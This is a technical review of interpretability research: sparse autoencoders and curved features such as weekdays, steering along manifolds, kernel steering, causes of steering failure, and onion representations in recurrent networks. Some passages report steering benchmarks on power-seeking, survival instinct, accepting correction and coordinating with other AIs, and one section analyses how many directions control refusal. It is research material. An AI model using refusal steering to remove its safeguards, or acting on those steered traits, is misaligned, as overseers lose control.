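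TopK avoids this problem because it ranks the latents, and lengthening an activation doesn't change their order, so it could tile a circle at any radius. In the Llama study, Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders divide the space around the days by angle, while L1 autoencoders divide it with flat boundaries. The reassuring experiment may therefore not apply to TopK, which Gao and colleagues used for their largest dictionary.

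### Changing the encoder or the atom

One proposed fix, the matching pursuit autoencoder from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changes only the encoder, which selects latents one at a time. On four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer), it explained more of the variation in their activations than standard autoencoders did with a similar number of active latents. Selecting another latent also never increases its reconstruction error, whereas a TopK autoencoder's error can rise if it keeps more latents than it did in training.

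The matching pursuit autoencoder was built for hierarchies of concepts. In a test with 20 artificial concepts, nine of them children of three broader ones, the ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders learned atoms for the children that drifted towards those of their parents. The Matryoshka design kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. The matching pursuit version recovered both the levels and the sibling relations, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much.

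Sequential selection still favors splitting the circle of weekdays into separate atoms. With three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, the algorithm first picks the Monday atom for Tuesday, which leaves an error of length 0.78. Adding the atom at 120 degrees reduces the error to 0.39, and the algorithm must take further steps to remove the rest. With one atom per day, one step represents Tuesday exactly. As long as each atom is a single direction and each active atom counts against the limit, representing a circle in pieces takes fewer active atoms.

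A block-sparse featurizer changes the atom itself. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions, each of which spans a subspace. The reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

where each z is now a list of b numbers, positive or negative, and each D is a block. This has the same form as the revised superposition hypothesis that Engels and colleagues proposed. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the longest lists and sets the others to zero. The length of a list measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction within the block gives the value, such as the day of the week.

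One block with two directions can represent all seven weekdays. Using seven separate blocks would still require one active block for any given day, so splitting no longer reduces the sparsity penalty. Fel and colleagues derive this penalty from a statistical model in which each block is either off or equally likely to take any value inside a ball. Under this model, the most probable reconstruction minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block, whatever value the block takes.

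They tested three versions on artificial sums of known manifolds, alongside an ordinary TopK autoencoder and two other methods with multidimensional units, SMixAE and MFA. The score is the share of a manifold's variation that its best-matching unit reconstructs. A method given the true subspaces scored 0.99.

| Method | Original version | Modified by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93–0.97 | |
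| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE improved when the researchers let it use negative values and select whole blocks. MFA treats each activation as coming from one region of the space, so it can't represent a sum of several manifolds. It improved when the researchers added the contributions of its subspaces. These comparisons favour blocks because the researchers generated the data from the same model that block sparsity assumes.

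The comparison on real activations used description length, the number of bits needed to specify an activation to a given accuracy. Some of those bits record which blocks or atoms are active. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the corresponding 24 atoms in an ordinary dictionary of 12,288 takes about 247 bits. But a block code must also specify every coordinate inside each active block, which takes extra bits, so it saves bits overall only if the directions in a block tend to be needed together.

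In DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks with several directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The best block size was two to four directions for the version whose directions are at right angles within each block. It was one to three for the version with the fewest constraints, so single directions were sometimes at least as good. Fel and colleagues note that the differences near the optimum are small, and they emphasize the general trend over any particular size.

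Even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average. From this, Fel, Kowal and Byun infer in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. The measurement doesn't quite establish this, because a block can combine several one-dimensional features that often occur together. The training rule doesn't penalize an active block for using another dimension. Two independent properties in one block would also count as two dimensions, although Engels and colleagues would call that feature reducible. To support the inference, someone would have to check how many blocks can be split.

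The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are a better test because researchers already knew which variable to look for. Individual neurons and sparse autoencoder latents each respond to curved lines in a narrow range of orientations, while a single block was active at every orientation. As the researchers rotated the line, 59% of the block's variation followed a wave that repeats every 360 degrees, 18% followed one that repeats every 180 degrees, and 12% followed one that repeats every 120 degrees. The 180-degree wave explains an earlier observation that some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

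All of these tests on real networks used image models, so they don't show that a block would recover the circle of weekdays from Llama. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language would fit it poorly, much as ordinary atoms fit manifolds poorly, and they expect hierarchical or temporal structure to need a different kind of unit.

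## What does a steering vector do to a curved feature?

A sparse dictionary can cover a curved feature with many atoms, each representing a short stretch of the curve. A steering vector is a single direction, so adding it moves activations in a straight line rather than along the curve.

### From Monday to Thursday

On the circle of weekdays from earlier, which has a radius of 1 and Monday at (1, 0), the steering vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding the whole vector to Monday gives exactly Thursday, but adding only part of it, or adding it to a different day, causes problems.

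Adding half the vector moves Monday to the midpoint of the straight line, which is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The midpoint lies in the right direction, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its dot product with each of them is 0.20, compared with 0.90 for the point halfway along the arc. Suppose the model scores each day at five times the dot product with that day's direction, gives one unrelated token a fixed score of 2, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax.

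| Activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other days | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 73.6% | 11.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 3.7% |
| Halfway along the arc | 1.6% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Halfway along the line | 7.7% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 7.9% | 44.2% |

Near the centre, no day scores highly and all the days have similar probabilities, so the unrelated token is the most likely output. Monday leads for the first 32% of the line, the unrelated token for the next 37%, and Thursday for the rest. Tuesday and Wednesday never lead. The scores of five and two are arbitrary. Without the unrelated token, Tuesday and Wednesday would lead for a short stretch, each with a probability of 29% at the midpoint.

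Adding the whole vector to Tuesday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies well outside the circle and is closest in direction to Thursday. If the vector meant "three days later", the result would be Friday. A rotation would move every day forward by three, but adding a fixed vector cannot, because the seven moves point in seven different directions. Those moves add up to zero, so the difference in means between "three days later" and the original days is the zero vector.

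Projecting out a single direction also leaves most of the concept in place. Removing the horizontal axis moves Tuesday to (0, 0.78) and Sunday to (0, −0.78), which are as far apart as before. A researcher has to remove the whole plane to erase the day.

### Steering along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) compares straight and curved paths through the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model which day comes four days after Monday, along with similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They recorded activations at layer 28, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer into one point, called a centroid. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the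 centroid for Wednesday. They then fitted a cubic spline, a type of smooth curve, through the centroids in order.

The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They took the square root of each probability and measured the straight-line distance between the resulting lists, divided by √2 so that the distance is 1 when no outcome has a positive probability in both lists. The averaged outputs for weekdays also form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability left over from its top answer to neighbouring days.

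If the two curves match, centroids that are far apart on one should also be far apart on the other. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of centroids in two ways, along the activation curve and in a straight line, and correlated each measure with the distance along the output curve.

To test whether the curve affects behaviour, they steered between every pair of values. They took 50 points along each path, substituted each point for the model's own activation, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. An output p departs from a natural output q by

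−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + √(p₃q₃) + …)

This distance is zero if the two outputs are identical. In the weekday example, the outputs at the two midpoints are 0.28 apart. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on the output curve and added it up over the path.

| Values | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line | Departure along the curve | Departure in a straight line |
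|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations come from unsteered activations, and for weekdays they are a weak test, because even on a perfect circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the arc. The lower value of 0.89 implies that the real curve is less regular than a circle. The gap is much wider for ages, as we would expect, because sequences with two ends tend to form rippled curves.

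The steering results are stronger evidence. Steering along the curve kept outputs closer to natural ones than steering along a straight path, by a factor of 2.8 on average. On the curve, probability moved in order from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas on the straight path it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together became more likely than any single value, as in the calculation above.

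The researchers also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Months and letters gave similar results, but for ages the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The optimiser did not use the activation curve, although it searched only 32 of the 64 components in which the researchers had fitted that curve.

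In another experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, a layout the model could not have learned in training, and gave the model a random walk over them. They fitted a surface to the activations, and steering along one of its axes changed the row but barely changed the column. They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, while along the curve it moved smoothly uphill. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 in this task, but that figure deserves less weight because the two sets of distances were not independent. The researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the activations themselves.

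All of these concepts have known values in a known order, and in the language tasks the model's answer is one of those values. The researchers needed that knowledge to place the centroids in order along a curve. They acknowledge that they have not tested abstract behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), or outputs longer than one token.

Unlike ordinary steering, their method also replaced activations instead of adding to them, so every prompt received the same vector at a given point on the path. The experiment therefore shows that points on the curve produce better outputs than points on the line, but it doesn't test whether adding a vector to move an activation along the curve would preserve everything else in the activation.

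In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested a steering vector on Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 produced activations along a curve. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300, then added half of it to the activations for 300. The model's predictions then had a mean of about 500, as intended, but their spread was far too wide. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread closer to 100.

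Steering along a straight path doesn't have to widen the distribution. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with the same spread gives another normal distribution, halfway between them and no wider. If the model's scores had matched normal distributions exactly and depended linearly on the activation, the straight path would have been correct. Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication come before the scores. So the error must come from the normalisation or from scores that don't exactly match a normal distribution.

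They also found a clear difference between reading and steering. A set of linear probes identified which mean the list had with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs further along the curve. The two studies share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

### Letting the direction vary

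A researcher who wants to make a model more honest has two groups of examples, not an ordered series. Like the difference in means, kernel methods need only the two groups, but the direction they push an activation depends on that activation. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two activations are. It behaves like a dot product in a larger space, which the researcher never has to construct.

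*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) uses the kernel (x · y + γ)ᵖ, where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. When p is 2, this equals a dot product between longer vectors that also contain the squares and products of the original coordinates. A straight step in the space of these longer vectors corresponds to a curved path in activation space. The method finds the principal components of the longer vectors and the difference between the two groups' averages in those components. During a run, it converts each activation to these components, adds a multiple of the difference, and estimates which activation corresponds to the result. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the components left out.

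On artificial data spread over patches of a sphere, linear and curved steering performed about equally when the curvature was low, and linear steering degraded badly when it was high. Results on two small language models were more mixed. Multiple-choice scores are percentage-point changes in the probability of the target answer. For open-ended text, another language model rated the change in each trait on a 100-point scale.

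| Target | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (open-ended) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (open-ended) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
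| Excitement (open-ended) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (open-ended) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball beat linear steering in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended text it won three, tied one and lost four, two of them by a wide margin. Raval and colleagues describe it as consistently better than linear steering, which is fair for the multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended text.

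Their direct evidence for curvature is also weaker than it appears. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations, measured through the decoder, by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. Ratios above 1 are supposed to indicate curvature, but a decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space.

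Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, start from a score instead of a set of components. For an activation x, the score is

S(x) = average of k(x, b) over target examples b − average of k(x, a) over source examples a

Each steering step moves x in the direction that raises the score fastest. If k is the ordinary dot product, that direction is the difference in means, wherever x is. The researchers mostly use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is close to 1 when x and y are much closer together than σ and close to 0 when they are far apart. Nearby examples therefore have the most influence on the step, which moves x toward target examples and away from source examples.

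Suppose the source examples lie at −0.5 and 0.5 on a line and the target examples at −3 and 3. Both groups have a mean of zero, so the difference-in-means steering vector is also zero. With σ = 2, the kernel method moves the activation at 0.5 towards 3 and the one at −0.5 towards −3.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-9B with multiple-choice questions and an instruction that discouraged the target behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the target answer across 50 questions for each behaviour.

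| Behaviour | Unsteered | Linear | Curveball | Kernelized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
| Accepting correction | 0.1% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% |
| Survival instinct | 43.7% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Sycophancy | 53.2% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.7% |

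Kernelized steering beat the linear vector by 9 to 11 points on three behaviours and by less than one on a fourth. No method had much effect on survival instinct or sycophancy. Curveball did worse than the linear vector on two behaviours. When discussing another test, the researchers note that the original Curveball study fitted the method to 1,500 to 2,000 examples, so a much smaller set may put it at a disadvantage.

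Better results from a nonlinear method don't prove that the concept is curved. A steering direction that varies between inputs would also work better if the target examples formed two separate clusters, and Raval and colleagues found clusters. When they divided the source activations for one behaviour into groups and computed a linear vector for each, those vectors differed considerably from the overall one. It's also possible that the gains don't depend on modelling the geometry precisely. A less demanding approximation by Abdullaev and colleagues, based on only 64 examples, raised the result for accepting correction from 43.5% to 51.8%.

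Neither kernel method could shift every weekday forward by three days, because the source and target groups would be the same seven points, with no difference between them in any space. With a fitted curve, a researcher could in principle add three days to each activation's position along it. This is possible because the curve shows which weekday each activation represents, information that the kernel methods don't use.

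### How many dimensions does refusal have?

Refusal is one of the best-known examples of a concept with a single direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably in two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. One dimension was enough for refusals triggered by safety training, but five were not enough for refusal in general contexts, such as when the model is instructed to decline every request.

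The answer therefore depends on which behaviour "refusal" covers. Several directions, each used alone, also gave similar control over safety refusals. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who identified multiple independent refusal directions and multidimensional cones of such directions.

A concept can occupy several dimensions even when one direction is sufficient to steer it. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, but adding the vector from Monday to Thursday still replaces Monday with Thursday exactly. The failure of five dimensions also doesn't show that refusal is curved, because it could lie in a flat subspace with more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues also built their subspaces from the main patterns in the differences between examples, and those patterns may include variation that has little to do with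 refusing.

### Other reasons why steering fails

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that linear steering in general is brittle because it treats a curved space as flat. The brittleness is well documented. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, cite earlier work in which steering vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* accepts that linear steering succeeds when a concept lies on a straight line, but steering can be unreliable even then.

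One possible cause of unreliable steering is the examples used to compute the vector. Braun studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates a nonlinear representation.

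However, unrelated variation is a simpler explanation for poor agreement between the differences. Suppose every difference is the sum of the same concept vector, of length 1, and unrelated variation of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine between a typical difference and the concept vector is then 0.45. If the unrelated variation is independent from pair to pair, averaging 100 pairs shrinks its length to about 0.2 and raises the cosine to 0.98. The average is therefore a good steering vector for a perfectly linear concept, even though the individual differences agree poorly.

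More examples should therefore fix unreliability that comes from this kind of noise. But another of Braun's results suggests that noise is not the only cause. Seven types of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the vectors tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. This suggests that whether steering works depends more on the behaviour than on the particular vector.

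Overlap between concepts could also make steering depend on the input. In the earlier superposition example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Adding 0.4v₁ to a zero activation gives a reading of 0.4 along v₁. Adding the same vector to an activation that already contains v₂ gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. So a steering vector that works on one input can fail on another, even though all three features are linear.

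Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a general account in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. (This is not the Gao of the GPT-4 autoencoder study.) For each text, they define an axis from its current activation to one that produces fluent text expressing the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many texts rarely lies exactly along this axis, and the part perpendicular to the axis mixes the target concept with others. Depending on the mixture, this part either helps the concept appear or hinders it.

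They prove that the axis and the steering vector are not enough to predict which will happen, because different mixtures can produce the same difference between activations. In the triangle, for example, adding one unit of the first feature has the same effect on the activation as removing one unit of each of the other two.

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. When they reduced the sideways part of the vector, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. As the theory predicts, texts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034). This is weak support, since curved features could produce the same result. The experiments show that irregular steering is compatible with linear concepts, but not how often overlap causes it.

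Azizi and colleagues study how the layers after the edit respond to small changes in the steering vector. They measure how quickly the effect of such a change varies, using the second derivatives of a loss that is low when the model is likely to produce a chosen target token. In a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes cause large, erratic swings in the output. This curvature in the model's response is different from a curve along which a concept's values lie.

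Azizi and colleagues treated the 15 sharpest directions as one group. These are fewer than 0.5% of the available dimensions but typically account for 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length, so the difference in means picks up more of them than a random vector would. In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, steering with only the sharp part moved behaviour the wrong way on more than half of the inputs, averaged over steering strengths. Removing that part barely changes the vector, whose cosine with the original stays above 0.97. Yet the cleaned vector did better in open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested.

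If the main problem were that the concept is curved, it would be surprising for cleaning the vector to fix it, because the cleaned vector is still one fixed direction. But the two explanations can overlap, because a straight path through a curved feature can lead into a region where the output is unusually sensitive to small shifts. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, for example, a sideways shift of 0.1 rotates the activation by about 24 degrees, compared with 6 degrees on the circle itself.

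Unreliable steering alone is thus not proof of nonlinear encoding. The explanations do predict different remedies:

| Cause of failure | Can the concept be linear? | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy examples | Yes | More pairs, or cleaner ones |
| Overlapping concepts | Yes | A vector fitted to the individual text |
| Sharp sensitivity | Yes | Removing a small part of the vector |
| Curved feature | Only in the sense of a flat subspace | A path that follows the curve |

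A direction whose meaning changes with the context could cause the same steering failures as a curved feature, and would also require a vector fitted to the text. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to try the remedies on the same behaviours in the same model. So far, they have found the clearest curves for weekdays, months, letters and numbers, while most complaints about unreliable steering concern behaviours such as sycophancy. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet tested whether those behaviours have comparable curves.

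## Can a concept be stored so that no fixed subspace holds it?

Circles and curves take up more than one dimension, but each lies in a flat subspace that is the same for every input. A network that stored several concepts along one line and distinguished them only by length would be a more serious problem for the linear representation hypothesis.

### Two digits in one number

Suppose a network has a single dimension and stores two digits in it as h = t₁ + 0.1t₂, so that 3 and 7 become 3.7. To recover the second digit, we have to find the first, subtract it, and multiply the remainder by 10.

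A linear readout cannot skip the subtraction, because in one dimension it can only stretch and shift h. The values 3.7, 4.2 and 4.7 have second digits of 7, 2 and 7, so no threshold on h separates high second digits from low ones. If all pairs of digits are equally common, the best linear prediction has an R² of 0.99 for the first digit and 0.01 for the second.

Editing the second digit is easier than reading it. Subtracting 0.5 changes a second digit of 7 to 2, whatever the first digit is. But adding 0.5 to 3.7 gives 4.2, which changes both digits, so we need to know the current second digit before choosing the edit.

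In a larger space, the same trick can store a list of words. Each word gets its own direction, at right angles to the rest, and the words are added together at scales of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The list "cat, dog, cat" becomes 1.16 × cat + 0.4 × dog. The largest component is cat, so the first word is "cat". Subtracting cat at scale 1 leaves 0.16 × cat + 0.4 × dog, so the second word is "dog". Subtracting dog at scale 0.4 leaves 0.16 × cat, so the third word is "cat". This works for any list because each scale is less than half the one before, so the scales of all the later words add up to less than the scale of the current one.

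The list is still a sum of vectors, so the assumption that concepts add holds. The assumption that a vector's length measures the strength of its concept fails, because shrinking the dog vector to 0.4 of its length moves the word one place later in the list without making it any less "dog". The assumption that each concept has its own direction also fails if the concept is "the second word is dog", because "the first word is dog" has the same direction. The full list lies in the fixed subspace spanned by all the word vectors, but no smaller subspace within it holds the second word alone.

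### Networks that repeat a sequence

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of storage in trained networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single vector, the hidden state. The researchers used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which a gate for each entry of the state controls how much new input replaces the old value. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units on a million random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. After reading a sequence, the network had to repeat it, receiving each token it produced as its next input. The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of new sequences without error, and the larger ones repeated all of them.

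The researchers first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran the network on two sequences and copied the values of the dimensions assigned to some positions from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should produce the first sequence with the tokens at those positions taken from the second. The intervention worked for the two largest networks and almost never for the three smallest.

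Their second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs help when a network receives its own output, because after producing "dog" it can find the pair that begins with "dog" and produce the other half. A sequence with repeated tokens needs some further mechanism. The hypothesis explained the medium-sized networks, but not those with 48 or 64 units.

The researchers based a third hypothesis on how the gates behaved. In the largest network, the gates for different entries closed sharply at different positions, which left each token in its own part of the state. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers call the result an onion representation because the network can reach a token only by peeling off the ones before it.

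To test the onion hypothesis, they replaced one token with another at position j by changing the hidden state h to

h′ = h + s(E_new − E_old), where s = gγʲ + βj + b

Here E_new and E_old are vectors for the two tokens, and s is the scale for position j. The researchers learned the token vectors and, for each entry of the state, separate values of the numbers g, γ, β and b. The table gives the accuracy of all three kinds of edit and of a linear probe for reading the whole sequence from the state.

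| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

When the researchers fixed γ and β instead of learning them, the onion edit's accuracy dropped to 21%. On the 64-unit networks, a nonlinear probe designed to decode the whole sequence at once reached 4%, little better than the linear probe. A probe that decoded one token at a time, subtracting each at the right scale before finding the next, reached 97%.

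The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because those networks also close their gates in order, and a separate scale for each entry can imitate that pattern. The evidence that the small networks use onions is therefore that the onion edit works on them and the linear edits fail.

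Those failures would mean little if the linear tests could not work on small networks, so the researchers also trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence. With 64 units, these networks solved the task, and the edit to pairs worked 95% of the time. A linear probe reached 89%, while the onion edit worked only 41% of the time. So when a network of this size has linear subspaces, the linear methods can find them.

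The same check complicates the explanation that small networks run out of room for separate directions. Csordás and colleagues point out that a direction for every token at every position would take about 300 directions, while an onion needs only 30. That may be why a network without feedback did not do well with 48 units. But 64 units were enough for linear storage, so at that size the onion depended on the network receiving its own output, which lets the network remove one token at a time.

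### Finding an onion with the usual tools

A sparse autoencoder with one atom per word could reconstruct the "cat, dog, cat" example exactly, and the label "dog" would be correct. But it would be a mistake to read the latent's value as the strength of the concept, because the value marks a position. Sparsity would also corrupt the order. An L1 penalty of λ = 0.5 lowers every active latent by 0.25, so a word in second place falls from 0.4 to 0.15 and looks like it is in third. TopK removes the smallest latents first, so it drops the words at the end of the list.

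A steering vector does better at first. The difference in means between lists with "dog" second and lists with "cat" second is 0.4 × (dog − cat), and adding it to any list with "cat" second replaces "cat" with "dog" exactly. Doubling the vector turns "bird, cat, fish" into "bird, dog, dog" rather than strengthening the effect, because the extra length carries over into the next position.

### Are there onions in transformers?

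There appears to be no published example of an onion representation in a transformer. Csordás and colleagues thought one could emerge there but did not test this. Geiger, Harding and Icard write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that nobody had found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable (one that the model uses in its computation) in any pretrained large language model. Geiger also worked on the onion study, so he is not inclined to dismiss such cases. Geiger and colleagues count Engels and colleagues' multidimensional features as linear. One team reported a nonlinear representation of the board in a small GPT trained on the board game Othello, but Geiger and colleagues cite later work that disputes this.

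*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines whether some attention heads encode a token's position in the length of the vector they write. The correlation between length and position was at most 0.31 in absolute value. The heads instead wrote position as a smooth curve in two fixed dimensions. This is evidence against magnitude coding for position, a natural candidate, but a transformer might store many other things by length.

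*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that because a transformer's output scores are linear in its final activation and many tokens share properties, a model with limited room has to give each shared property one direction that works in every context. However, the GRUs also had a linear output step, and the small ones still learned onion representations. A linear output requires only that the next token be linearly readable, so the network can store later tokens in other ways.

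The better reason to expect few onions in transformers is that attention can read the activations of earlier tokens, so a transformer doesn't have to pack a whole sequence into one vector. State-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, however, carry a compressed state forward, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with those models in mind. They also concede that an onion only suits a sequence that the network reads back in order or in reverse. It can't serve as general storage because the network has to remove the first four items to reach the fifth.

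### What happens when any map is allowed

If some concepts are nonlinear, researchers can search for them with nonlinear tools, but a sufficiently flexible tool will find any concept they look for, even one the model doesn't represent.

The problem is clearest in causal abstraction, a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and an alignment map, which converts activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. If the network implements the algorithm, swapping a variable's coordinates between two runs of the network should change its output just as swapping the variable changes the algorithm's output. The share of swaps for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. The first two tests on the GRUs swapped coordinates in this way, with a rotation as the alignment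 map.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not find the obvious algorithm (compare the objects in each pair, then compare the two results) by assigning whole neurons to its variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal it. In this framework, the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that linear maps are enough.

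Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the maps, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
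- The network has enough layers and dimensions to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that itself implements the algorithm, in effect as a lookup table of correct answers. Since there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, the map can write a unique code for the whole input into every coordinate. Any coordinate assigned to a variable then contains enough information to work out that variable's value. A swap usually produces a combination of codes that no real input would produce. The map can send each such combination to any activation, so it is defined to send it to one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting.

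Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states counts, claims that an object implements a computation become trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the object must also have the right causal structure. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes that reply look incomplete, because the maps in the theorem satisfy the causal test for every swap between real inputs.

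### Experiments on untrained networks

A theorem about lookup tables may not matter in practice, because a researcher has to learn the map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, the most flexible being reversible neural networks.

The first experiment used a small network, with three layers of 16 units, on a task that involved comparing pairs. With linear maps, accuracy for the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stored the algorithm's variables in an accessible form there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network doesn't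 solve the task, so the result is separate evidence that a map can achieve high accuracy even when the network hasn't learned the algorithm.

Even nonlinear learned maps reached only about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that simply stores the first object. They could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not the full set of 1.28 million. The researchers found no two inputs with the same activations, so they think the maps lacked the capacity to express the solution in the proof.

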